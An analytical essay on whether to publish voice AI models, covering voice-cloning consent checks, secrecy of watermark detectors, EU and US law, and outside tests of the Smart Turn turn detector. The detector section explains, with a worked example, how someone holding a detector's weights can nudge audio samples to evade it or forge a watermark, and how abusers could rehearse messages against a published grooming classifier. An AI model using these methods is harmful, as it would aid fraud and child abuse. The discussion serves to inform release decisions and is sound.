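Someone who doubts that a developer can cleanly remove the dangerous part of a model may prefer not to publish the model at all. Meta withheld the model and code for Voicebox, a speech generator, in June 2023 because of the risk of misuse. In March 2024 OpenAI limited Voice Engine, which copied a voice from a 15-second sample, to a small group of partners who had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent.

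The strongest argument for holding back part or all of a model is that a developer can publish weights later but can't recall them, and nobody knows how much a new voice-cloning model will help scammers. However, the capability being withheld may become common in the meantime. Two and a half years after Meta judged Voicebox too risky to publish, Microsoft's VibeVoice-Realtime, a model with downloadable weights, had passed it on speaker similarity. Microsoft measured a score of 0.695 for its model on a standard set of English recordings and listed Voicebox at 0.662, although it withheld the encoder that produced its result.

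When a model stays on a server, every request reaches the host from an account. For example, developers must attach a key to each call to use Mistral's current speech models, according to Mistral's *Voice*. If the host has kept records, it can use such keys to trace a reported fake to the customer who made it, then cancel that customer's access. A publisher can't do this once someone has downloaded the model, because it has no record of how they use it.

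The host can also refuse to create a voice until it has evidence of consent. Speechify, which sells synthetic speech, requires the speaker to make a recording at a microphone while the customer sets up the voice. Its *Voice cloning consent* describes consent as "a precondition of creation here and not a policy checkbox". Speechify's earlier system was closer to a checkbox, since the customer sent the speaker's full name and email address with the request.

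Speechify's move from one system to the other shows that a company hosting its own model can change the rules for every customer with a single update. On 23 September 2026 it switched off the old form for all of them, including those whose software still used an earlier version of the service. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that any request in the old style now fails. If the company had published its cloner instead, it could have released a stricter version, but people who didn't want the new check would have kept the old one.

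A fraudster might get past these checks by generating the spoken consent statement with a different cloner. Requiring a live response to a prompt makes that harder than accepting an uploaded file, though a fast cloner could perhaps respond live too. Consent checks also bind only the customers of the company that runs them. *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, October 2026) listed a voice-cloning model from Qwen that anyone could download in a 2.5-gigabyte file and use under the Apache 2.0 licence. A scammer whom Speechify turns away can use that model instead. The case for hosting a cloner is therefore strongest when it is clearly better than the public ones, and weakens as they catch up.

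Mistral's latest models show that "not published" can mean more than one thing. The company launched Voxtral 3, three speech recognisers and a speech generator, on 20 October 2026. Le Recul, a French site that tests AI products, checked the licences and reports in *Voxtral 3* (2026) that the public can't download any of the four, a first for the Voxtral range. Bartlett's title is not quite right, however, because Mistral offers the models for "self-deployment" on a customer's own machines as well as through the company's servers, according to its own *Voxtral 3*. Le Recul reports that customers have to arrange self-deployment with the sales team.

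When customers deploy a model themselves, the developer loses some of the safeguards that hosting is supposed to provide. Mistral still knows who the customer is and has a contract to enforce, so self-deployment is far from public release. But the customer decides where the audio goes and whether anyone keeps it. Mistral advertises this control, which is a good reason for a hospital or a bank to buy. It also means Mistral may have no record to search if an employee uses the speech generator to imitate a colleague.

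The same conflict exists on the host's own servers, where the host can't offer both full privacy and full traceability. Investigating abuse requires records of what people said or generated, and keeping those records exposes the honest majority to leaks and snooping. Mistral promotes Voxtral 3 for its accuracy, expressive voices and control over data. The release shows how a developer can withhold a model, but it is weak evidence that anyone at Mistral considered the model too dangerous to publish.

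### Why the maker of a detector might want secrecy

A voice cloner can harm people when it works, but the danger with a detector is that publishing its weights may help someone make it fail. The Meta researchers who developed AudioSeal, a watermark for synthetic speech, state this concern most clearly.

AudioSeal watermarks speech using two networks trained together. One adds an inaudible signal to the speech, and the other, the detector, estimates how likely it is that the signal is present in each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), the developers' paper, tests various attacks and concludes that "the detector's weights have to be kept private" for watermarking to remain effective, because attacks are otherwise easy to construct.

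During training, a program calculates how the score would change if each weight were slightly higher or lower. Anyone with the weights can run the same calculation on the audio instead, to find out whether raising or lowering each sample would reduce the score. If *g*ᵢ is the rate at which the score *z* changes with sample *i*, and the attacker shifts every sample by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers *z*, then *z* falls by about ε times the sum of all the |*g*ᵢ|.

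Each shift can be tiny because there are so many of them. Suppose a detector gives one second of synthetic speech a *z* of 3, which the formula used in Smart Turn converts to a score of 0.95. Suppose also that samples range from −1 to 1 and that the average |*g*ᵢ| is 0.2. Moving each of the 16,000 samples by 0.001 lowers *z* by 16,000 × 0.2 × 0.001, or 3.2. The new *z* is −0.2 and the score is 0.45, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags the clip. A listener would notice faint noise at most. The straight-line estimate is accurate only for small changes, so a real attacker would repeat the calculation over several steps.

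Without the weights, an attacker has to send altered clips to the detector and watch the score. Testing the samples one at a time would take about 16,000 queries to find what an attacker with the weights can learn in one calculation. More efficient methods need far fewer queries, but the attacker still has to send many similar clips, and the host can count them, slow them down or block the account. The host can make the search even harder by returning only a yes or no instead of a score.

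An attacker who can lower the detector's score for a fake can also raise it for a genuine recording, so that the recording appears to carry a watermark. A politician caught on tape could then cite the detector's result as proof that the tape is synthetic. For journalists and courts, this may be the worse failure because it discredits genuine evidence.

Detectors that look for traces of synthesis instead of a deliberate watermark have a further weakness, because developers of speech generators already use networks of this kind as training aids. *Voxtral TTS* describes how Mistral trained eight classifiers to distinguish real audio from reconstructed audio. To improve the sound of Voxtral's encoder and decoder, Mistral then adjusted them until both kinds of audio produced similar activity in every layer of the classifiers. Someone with the weights of a fraud detector could use it in the same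 way to train a generator that evades it, without having to alter each clip. This method requires access to the activity inside the detector, which someone who sees only a hosted detector's final score doesn't have.

An offender needs no mathematics to evade a classifier that looks for grooming or threats. An adult who wants to contact children could rehearse messages against a downloaded model until they score below a likely threshold. Practising privately avoids the risk that a failed attempt on a live platform might bring a ban or a police report, and it shows how close each message came, which the platform doesn't. Publishing a child-safety classifier therefore reduces its deterrent effect, even if its measured accuracy stays the same.

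Roblox has nevertheless published both its voice safety classifier and Sentinel, its grooming detector, so at least one company with a lot to lose accepted this risk. A platform that publishes a classifier can still keep its thresholds private, combine the score with account histories, or run a newer version than the one it released. Sentinel may also be harder to practise evading than a classifier of single messages, because it looks for a pattern across many of them.

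### The objection that security should not depend on secrecy

Security engineers have long objected to arguments like these. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the machine, as long as the key is safe. Designs leak, and a designer who relies on secrecy may never learn about a flaw that an enemy has already found. Modern cryptographers publish their methods so that others can try to break them, and trust the ones that survive.

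Part of this reply carries over to speech detectors. Employees can leak weights, and attackers can learn a good deal from a hosted detector without having its weights. Secrecy also hides ordinary mistakes. Resemble AI's *The Watermark Shortcut* discusses a fault that testers found in a vendor's closed speech detector using only its public interface, and reports that the vendor confirmed the cause. Fraudsters can find such faults the same way, and they won't tell the vendor.

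But a cipher's secret is a short key that is separate from the method, and a user who suspects a leak can pick a new key immediately. A classifier's weights are both the method and the secret, so replacing them means training and testing a new model. The problem is worse with a watermark, because a new detector may not recognise the signal in speech that the old system marked. The operator would then have to keep running the compromised detector for years to check older recordings.

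Public scrutiny also achieves less for speech classifiers than for ciphers. When cryptographers find a hole in a cipher, its designers can often fix it or switch to a design that has resisted attack for decades. Nobody knows how to train a speech classifier that has no inputs of the kind described above. Developers can include known attacks in the training data, which usually makes new ones harder to find but doesn't rule them out. Publishing the weights would expose the classifier's weak spots to everyone, and its maker could only partly fix them.

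AudioSeal's release suggests a compromise close to Kerckhoffs's principle, in which the method is public and only the key is secret. Despite the warning in the paper, Meta published the weights of both networks, so researchers can study and attack the method. A company that wants to depend on it can train a private pair and treat those weights as the key. The same approach would suit an abuse classifier. The platform could publish the architecture, training code and perhaps an older model, and keep the current weights on its servers. Attacks on one network often work to some degree on another with a similar design, so the public version would still help attackers.

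If a detector is kept private, someone has to decide who may use it. A local newspaper that receives a suspicious recording on the eve of an election needs an answer within hours, and a detector that only its maker can run is no help. If the detector is open to the public, attackers can use it too. The operator can vet applicants, limit queries or withhold the exact score, but a reporter deciding whether to publish would want to know if the score was 0.51 or 0.99.

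## The case for regulating use instead of publication

European Union law allows a call centre to use software that detects anger in its customers' voices, but prohibits it from using the same software on its employees. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, gives both examples. The weights are the same in each case, so a regulator couldn't tell from inspecting them whether anyone was breaking the law. People who favour regulating use conclude that developers should be free to publish such a model, and that legal duties should fall on the deployer, the EU's term for whoever uses an AI system under their own authority.

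The deployer hears the complaints and decides whether a high score leads to a break or a dismissal. The publisher of a small classifier that anyone can download doesn't know who is running it or whose voices it is analysing.

Narrow models are also easy to replace, so an employer who couldn't download one emotion classifier could find or train another. A rule against monitoring employees' emotions covers every such classifier, including any the employer builds. The Commission adds that the rule binds employers whatever the supplier's terms of use say, so it applies even if the publisher's licence doesn't include the prohibition.

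### Deployers who are anonymous or abroad

A rule about use works only if someone can find the user. A scammer who clones a voice gives no name, may live in another country, and is already breaking fraud law, so another legal duty would hardly matter. The publisher of the cloning model is usually easy to identify and locate. Anthropic made a similar point in July 2026 about proposals to bar American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such a bar would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the people who carry them out are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

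Distance is the easier half of the objection to answer. According to *Article 2*, Holistic AI's copy of the current scope provisions, the EU's AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside the Union. A call centre in Manila that scores Spanish callers for a bank in Madrid is therefore covered, and the Spanish authorities can question the bank locally.

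Anonymity is less of an obstacle to enforcement for voice classifiers than for voice cloners. The organisations most likely to monitor emotions at work or screen callers by voice are employers, schools, banks and insurers, which regulators can find and fine, and whose staff might complain. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice. However, staff may not complain because they may not notice that software is scoring voices.

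The reply is much weaker for voice cloners. Supporters of use regulation can argue that scammers can already download other cloners, so restricting the next one would achieve little. This claim about marginal risk may be true, but it doesn't show that a rule about use would catch scammers either.

There is little evidence so far that the EU's rules deter even identifiable deployers. The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced an enforcement action a year after the bans took effect, and describes the power to enforce them as scattered among many national bodies. Six months is a short time to bring a case, and some employers may have stopped the banned practices. But nobody can yet tell whether the lack of enforcement action reflects compliance or a lack of inspections.

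### The open-source exemption and who counts as a publisher

The AI Act also regulates some publishers. It places many of its duties on the "provider", who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Article 2 exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans in Article 5, or fall under the transparency duties in Article 50. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns developers that these exemptions have limits.

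Not every downloadable model has a free and open-source licence in the Act's sense. Recital 102, which DATUREX reproduces, describes such a licence as one that lets users run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software or model. Smart Turn's BSD licence clearly fits that description. The licence on the public version of Voxtral TTS probably does not, because it forbids commercial use.

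Recital 103 also excludes from the exemption any component that a developer monetises, including through technical support or other related services. Posting a model on an open repository doesn't count as monetising it. A regulator could argue that the hosting Daily sells for voice agents is a service related to Smart Turn. Daily could answer that anybody can run the detector without buying anything, which seems the better argument.

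A hobbyist may not need the exemption. Under the Act, a developer places a system on the market only by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission counts free downloads as supply, but someone who trains a turn detector for fun and posts the file may not be engaged in commercial activity. The Act also treats a model as only part of a system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A file of weights on its own may therefore fall outside rules that would cover the same weights in a finished program. Many releases are somewhere in between, with weights, inference code and a demonstration page.

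### Banned uses and duties to inform people

Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The Commission interprets "workplace" to include job interviews. It interprets the exception narrowly, so an employer may not use these systems to measure general stress or look for burnout. The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, which include the sound of a voice, so it doesn't cover a program that judges mood from written text. Software that detects a raised voice isn't performing emotion recognition unless it also concludes that the person is angry.

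Another part of the article concerns biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their physical or behavioural traits. Holistic AI's *EU AI Act prohibited practices* summarises the ban as covering the inference of race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. This makes a classifier that guesses a caller's race from their voice unlawful, but not one that estimates age, which isn't on the list.

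The Act normally bars police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places. It treats most remote identification as high-risk, but leaves verification off the high-risk list, as when a bank compares a caller's voice with a stored sample to check that the caller is the customer they claim to be. The Act also bans untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, but the law firm Wiggin notes that it has no equivalent ban for voice samples. Someone who scrapes voices still has to comply with data protection law.

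The European Commission's *Article 50* sets out the transparency duties. The provider of a voice agent must design it so that callers learn they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The provider of a speech generator must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deepfakes.

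The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed several of these rules, mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. It also banned systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. Holistic AI's *Article 113* and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, give the new dates.

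| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on inferring emotions at work and in education, and sensitive traits from biometrics | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties to disclose AI voices, emotion recognition and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking synthetic audio | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by August; otherwise unchanged |
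| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, including audio | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### What the publisher of a component owes

Most small voice models end up inside someone else's product, and Article 25 of the Act divides the duties between the model's supplier and the product's maker. A company that builds a high-risk system must agree in writing with each component supplier on the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who offer a component to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement.

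The exception spares a volunteer from negotiating with every company that downloads a file. It also leaves the builder of the high-risk system with all the legal responsibility and no right to ask how the developer trained the model or where it fails. Smart Turn's users can look this up because Daily published the data. If a developer releases only the weights, the builder has to test the model or choose another. The rule therefore gives companies in regulated fields a reason to prefer full releases, though it doesn't require anyone to make one.

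A similar division applies when a company takes a finished system that isn't high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose. The company becomes the new provider, and under the Omnibus the original provider has to cooperate by supplying documentation, details of known failures and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A publisher might be able to do this with one sentence in a model card.

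General-purpose models don't qualify for the component exception, so a speech model can qualify only if it isn't general-purpose. Under a rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. Models that can do only a narrow range of tasks don't count as general-purpose even if they meet these criteria. inno3's *Open Source et IA* reports that the Commission puts models that only transcribe speech in this group.

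Even at a generous 10¹⁵ operations a second, Smart Turn's 53-minute training run comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/30,000 of the Commission's figure. This excludes OpenAI's earlier training of the encoder. The model also doesn't generate language. A large speech generator produces language as audio and could exceed the figure, but the Commission would probably exclude it too if it only reads out the text it receives, because that task is about as narrow as transcription.

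### The law applied to three published models

Daily has almost no obligations under the Act for publishing Smart Turn, a model that detects whether a caller has finished speaking. That task isn't a banned practice or a high-risk use, and it doesn't trigger the transparency duties. When a clinic uses the model in a booking agent, the company that built the agent has to make sure callers know they are talking to a machine.

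If another company puts the same file into a system that sorts emergency calls by urgency, that system is high-risk. From December 2027, its provider will have to manage risks, keep records and test accuracy, and should presumably find out how often the detector cuts off a frightened caller. Daily's legal position doesn't change. This is how supporters of the use-based approach intend it to work, because the duties increase with the stakes and fall on the company that chose the use.

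The Act allows a call centre to use an emotion classifier to warn staff about angry customers, provided that the centre tells the customers. If the centre records both sides of a call on a single track and runs the classifier on the whole recording, it will probably score the employee as well, which the Act forbids. The centre can avoid this by recording the two sides separately and analysing only the customer's. Whether the system is legal therefore depends on an audio setting that the publisher of the classifier never sees.

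The Commission allows call centres to analyse employees' voices for personal training, provided the results do not reach human resources staff or affect the employee's assessment or promotion. An inspector would have to look at who receives the scores, since the software would be the same in permitted and prohibited uses.

The publisher still has duties here, because emotion recognition is on the high-risk list whoever the target is. From December 2027, a developer who offers a complete emotion recognition system in the course of business will have to meet the requirements for high-risk providers, even if the system is free and open-source. A developer who publishes only the weights as a component has a good argument that the duties belong to whoever builds the system.

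The Omnibus adds an incentive to leave faulty systems unchanged. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. A developer who published an emotion classifier in 2026 might have fewer legal obligations if they leave its faults alone than if they redesign it.

The EU comes closest to regulating publication in its rules for voice-cloning generators. An open-source licence doesn't excuse the provider of a speech generator from marking its output. The marks must be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. Kyutai's objections to watermarks may affect how strong a mark the law can demand, but they don't allow a commercial publisher to leave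 the mark out.

The new ban on sexual deepfakes goes further because it covers audio, and its recitals mention voices. It applies to systems meant to produce such deepfakes, and to systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them "without requiring significant technical modification". A model that reads any text in any person's voice can produce sexual speech in a neighbour's voice. Since 2 December 2026, anyone placing such a model on the EU market has needed reasonable safeguards.

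It isn't clear what those safeguards are for a downloadable model. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and restricting use, and note that a provider's corrective measures may depend on its release strategy, "such as open-source releases". Withholding the voice encoder probably helps, since building a substitute looks like a significant technical modification. The Act could thus give developers a legal reason to withhold the encoder, as Kyutai did voluntarily.

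Deployers must disclose deepfakes, but in an obviously artistic or satirical work they need only acknowledge them in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A person who uses a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes has no deployer's duties. The Commission doesn't count crime as personal use, so scammers have these duties too, though fraud law will help their victims more than the duties will.

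### The American dispute over open weights

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its lawmakers spent much of 2026 arguing about the publication of model weights. The dispute grew after Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight language model that came close to the best American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of such models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Trump administration adviser David Sacks and others had charged that safety rules for open models could entrench the largest companies.

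On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government not to restrict open weights prematurely. The letter had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and the list later grew to about 270. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Anthropic was then the only leading AI laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

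The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". In response, they propose letting many people test the models and tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

Those two positions are easier to reconcile if the protection is a rule about use rather than a limit on publication. A limit on publication would come too late, because the weights are on thousands of computers by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm. But lawmakers can ban a practice after seeing what it does, and the ban applies to every copy of the model, old or new. The letter is therefore a stronger argument for regulating use than for having no regulation.

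Signing it also did not commit anyone to publish anything. Microsoft and Mistral both signed, although both had withheld the encoders of their speech generators. Three months later, Mistral launched Voxtral 3 without publishing its weights.

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where an attacker might need only a model and widely available materials, while a defence could take years to manufacture and distribute.

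Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He spoke favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models. A turn detector would plainly be exempt. A voice cloner probably would be too, because it can't design a virus or break into a network, and neither Amodei nor the letter discusses impersonation. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* also recommends regulating capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone. Risk is the useful criterion for voice models, because a cloner with little general capability can still do a lot of harm.

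American constitutional law gives legislators another reason to prefer rules about use. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. A law that forbids employers to score their workers' emotions regulates what employers do to workers, so it should be easier to defend. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, also ask whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models in practice.

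### American bills and laws on voices

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress on frontier AI, the most advanced models. None had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

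A threshold set for frontier models will miss small voice models. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to models starting at 10²⁶ training operations, about 30 million times the estimate for Smart Turn. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would be a poor fit for voice-cloning models even if it covered them, because a model used in a scam call does what its user intends.

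Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint, which is a set of measurements that identifies a person by their voice. People can sue for $1,000 if the company violated the law negligently and $5,000 if it did so recklessly or intentionally. A Chicago retailer that uses a published speaker-recognition model to verify callers needs their releases, but the model's developer does not if it never receives any audio, because it has not collected their voiceprints.

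A developer that computes voiceprints on its own servers is in a weaker legal position than one that only publishes the model, since it may be collecting the voiceprints itself. The law therefore gives developers a small incentive to publish speaker models instead of hosting them. The law probably doesn't affect turn detectors, which don't identify anyone.

Laws on unauthorised voice replicas do apply to some publishers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 allows people to sue anyone who makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice without authorisation. The NO FAKES Act, as reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas of one's voice and appearance, and liability for products designed primarily to make unauthorised ones. The publisher of a general voice cloner could point to its many lawful uses, but someone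 who retrained that cloner on one singer's recordings and posted the result without permission would find that defence much harder to make.

### Four questions of fact

People who agree about all of these laws can still disagree about publication, because they expect different things to happen after a release. The argument for publishing everything depends heavily on whether outsiders find and fix a model's faults. The argument for holding back depends on whether a developer can limit a release, or undo one that goes wrong. Regulating use makes most sense if the serious harm comes from how other people deploy a model and those people can prevent it. All three camps also make assumptions about how much a published narrow model gives misusers that they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

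## Does publication lead outsiders to find and fix faults?

Outsiders have found faults in Smart Turn that Daily's own accuracy figures don't show, and Daily has repaired at least one fault that users reported. But nearly everyone who published a test of Smart Turn had built a competing detector, and some tested Smart Turn under conditions Daily never designed it for. The most informative findings came from people who used not only the current weights but also old versions, the training data or the training code.

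### A Tamil detector built on a published design

Santhoshkumar V wanted a turn detector for Tamil phone calls. Smart Turn covers three Indian languages, Bengali, Hindi and Marathi, but no South Indian ones. In *TamilEOT*, published in September 2026, Santhoshkumar reports choosing to copy Smart Turn's design instead of inventing one because its weights, data and training code were all open.

The recordings came from 116 phone calls that a laboratory at IIT Madras had released with each speaker in a separate file, so it was clear who was talking. The finished dataset has 18,485 pauses, each labelled as the end of a turn or not. Santhoshkumar first used a common rule that counts a turn as finished if the other person spoke next and unfinished if the pause fell inside one segment of the human transcript. A listener then judged 197 clips without seeing the labels, and agreed with 95.9 percent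 of the "finished" labels but only 44.4 percent of the "unfinished" ones, because where a transcriber starts a new line is a poor guide to whether a sentence is complete. A Google language model that can process audio directly agreed with the listener on 97.5 percent of the clips and relabelled the collection for $5.69.

Santhoshkumar held back 30 calls with 4,168 pauses for testing. Smart Turn v3.2 classified 70.30 percent of the pauses correctly, while always answering "finished" would have scored 63 percent. After training on the other Tamil calls, a model of the same size scored 83.71 percent and a larger one scored 86.13 percent. Changing Smart Turn's threshold could not have closed the gap, because the best setting for these clips gave only 74 percent.

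Daily reports Smart Turn's false positives as a share of all clips, so they need the correction described earlier. For v3.2, false positives were 13.44 percent of all clips, but only 36.9 percent of the clips were unfinished turns. The model therefore mistook 36.4 percent of unfinished turns for finished ones (13.44 divided by 36.9). An agent using it would talk over a Tamil caller at more than a third of mid-turn pauses. The table applies the same correction to every model in the test and gives the share of finished turns each one missed, calculated from its accuracy and false positives.

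| Model | Accuracy | Unfinished turns called finished | Finished turns called unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Turn v3.0 | 65.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Smart Turn v3.2, 8 MB file | 70.3% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| Smart Turn v3.2, 32 MB file | 59.5% | 19.0% | 53.1% |
| Tamil model, 8.7 MB | 83.7% | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| Tamil model, 21 MB | 86.1% | 24.8% | 7.5% |

The larger Tamil model still interrupts at about a quarter of the pauses where the speaker hasn't finished. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.92 roughly halves the interruptions but lowers accuracy by about four points.

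The 70 and 86 percent figures come from different models. Pipecat published no trainable checkpoint for v3 (a copy of the weights that training software can load), so Santhoshkumar trained separate models from Whisper's encoder. The 21 MB model also has two and a half times as many weights as Smart Turn. The comparison between models of equal size, 70.3 against 83.7 percent, is fairer. Someone with the right skills can work around the missing checkpoint. MigoXV, in *SmartTurn V3.1 FP32*, recovered the weights of v3.1 from the 32 MB file and posted them in a standard format. That page recorded 23 downloads in a month, and Pipecat lists only one model fine-tuned from v3.

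The table shows that Smart Turn v3.2 was more accurate in Tamil than v3.0 but nearly twice as likely to interrupt. The two files of v3.2 also behaved very differently, although Daily offers them as the same model for different hardware. When Daily released v3.1, it found the larger file only about one point more accurate. Both files ranked the Tamil clips about equally well, but many clips scored above 0.5 with one file and below it with the other. A developer who chose a threshold using the large file and then deployed the small one could get an agent that is much quicker to start talking. Daily trained neither file on Tamil, so the difference between them may be far smaller in supported languages. Santhoshkumar could find these differences only because both files and the older version were available to download.

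Another experiment in the study found a fault outside the turn detector. Santhoshkumar played 500 of the test pauses through the software that a live agent would use, including the Silero voice activity detector. Silero did not register 39 of them as pauses, so the turn detector never ran on those. On the other 461, the turn detector's accuracy was 83.5 percent, compared with 86.1 percent when it received neatly cut clips. The drop is small enough that it could be due to chance.

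The study's labels all depend on one person's judgement of 197 clips. The same call-centre staff probably speak in both the training and the test calls, which would inflate the Tamil models' scores. Santhoshkumar trained the larger model three times with identical settings and got results up to 0.87 points apart. Other papers on turn detection often report smaller improvements than that without repeating the training, so some of those improvements may be noise.

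### Tests by people with a rival model

Daily's *Announcing Smart Turn v3 with CPU inference in just 12ms* reports 84.1 percent accuracy for Bengali. In *BanglaTurn*, Maruf (2026) tested Smart Turn v3 on 319 Bengali podcast clips and measured 69.3 percent. It missed 82 of the 159 finished turns and wrongly flagged 16 of the 160 unfinished ones as finished. Maruf's own detector missed 12 finished turns but wrongly flagged 38 unfinished ones.

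This test can't establish a 15-point shortfall in a supported language, which would be a serious fault. Maruf picked difficult clips by hand from a single podcast and was the only person to check the labels. Maruf's software also left almost no silence after a finished turn, typically a thousandth of a second. Pipecat normally runs Smart Turn after 0.2 seconds of silence, so the model may have missed endings that it would have caught on a real call. Daily's own Bengali test showed the opposite pattern of errors, with about twice as many false positives as misses. Daily's table had already given Bengali speakers reason to expect worse service than German speakers.

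Helwani, Do and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical End-of-Turn Model*, compared Smart Turn v3 with a detector they had built at Meta. On 357 samples of conversation, Meta's detector caught 87.7 percent of turn endings, with a median delay of 36 milliseconds. Smart Turn caught 58.9 percent, with a median delay of 900 milliseconds, but it had higher precision (68.4 percent against 57.2) and higher overall accuracy (69.7 percent against 62.4). Helwani and colleagues prefer high recall because they think a missed ending does more damage than an occasional interruption. Santhoshkumar considers interruption the more damaging error. Which detector is better depends on which error does more damage, and that may differ between a booking line and a counselling service.

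The delay also depends on how Meta ran the test. Helwani and colleagues gave Smart Turn a new eight-second window every 100 milliseconds and measured how long after the end of speech its score first crossed the threshold. Pipecat waits for a voice activity detector to report a pause and then runs Smart Turn once. The 900 milliseconds therefore don't measure the delay that Pipecat's users experience, and the model's computing time is only a small fraction of that figure.

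Other tests show the limits of the design more than faults in the weights. In *SpeakerTurn* (2026), Smart Turn classified 68.5 percent of 260 turns correctly when several people were talking. It receives no sample of the caller's voice, so it cannot identify which speaker is the caller. More training data alone wouldn't solve this problem. The result is useful for anyone planning to put an agent in a busy reception area.

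### Ninety-nine percent on its own benchmark

*XTurnix* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a text-based model for controlling turns and compares it with Smart Turn v3.2 and seven other published detectors. Smart Turn scored 98.8 percent on part of its own benchmark, 70.9 percent on LiveKit's and 54.6 percent on a third, SemanticVAD. A reader might conclude that Daily had tuned Smart Turn to its own test.

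A simpler explanation for the 98.8 percent is that Liu and colleagues used only clips ending with a hesitation such as "um" for their main comparison and reported the others separately. Daily's test data include a field called "endfiller" that records whether a clip ends this way.

| Detector | Clips that end in a filler | Clips marked as having no final filler |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Turn v3.2 | 99% | 88% |
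| XTurnix, after the first stage of training | 99% | 30% |
| XTurnix, after the second stage | 97% | 48% |
| TEN | 74% | 83% |
| FireRedChat | 9% | 75% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with no training for the task | 0% | 75% |

Qwen3-0.6B (last row), the language model from which Liu and colleagues built XTurnix, called every clip without a final filler "finished" and was right 75 percent of the time. It was never right on the clips with a final filler, which almost certainly means that all of those clips are unfinished turns. If so, a program that always answered "not finished" would score 100 percent on them. Smart Turn's 99 percent on those clips shows that it has learned to wait after an "um", but not that it can recognise the end of a turn. On the clips without a final filler, Smart Turn scored 88 percent, 13 points more than a program that always answered "finished" would.

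The choice of clips also helped XTurnix. Liu and colleagues write that their model ties with Smart Turn on Smart Turn's benchmark, but this is true only of the clips that end in a filler. The version that tied got 30 percent on the others. They argue that the labels there are ambiguous, since a speaker who completes a sentence may have finished or may be about to explain it. This is a fair criticism of a test made of isolated clips, and the ambiguity probably favours Smart Turn, whose developers labelled the training and test clips in the same way. But it doesn't justify leaving most of the benchmark out of the main comparison. Anyone can repeat the result, because Daily published the clips along with the field.

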